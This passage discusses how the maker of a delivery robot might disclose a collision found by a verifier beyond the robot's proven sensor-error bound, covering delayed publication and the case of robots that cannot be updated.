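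Suppose the delivery robot's maker has proved a property for errors of up to 5 centimetres per beam, but the verifier finds a collision at 8 centimetres and a replay confirms it. The maker could give the trace to an auditor and immediately tell owners that a failure exists beyond the proven limit and that a lower speed prevents it. It could publish the trace once it has retrained and re-verified the policy and most robots have the update.

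The hardest case is a robot that nobody can update. The trace remains dangerous for as long as the robot is in use, so it may never be safe to publish. Lohn and Hoffman report that the UK government does not disclose vulnerabilities in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design", and warn that the same policy for machine learning could leave users unaware of the risks. Owners need to know the conditions under which the robot is unsafe so that they can restrict its use or withdraw it, but they don't need the trace for this.
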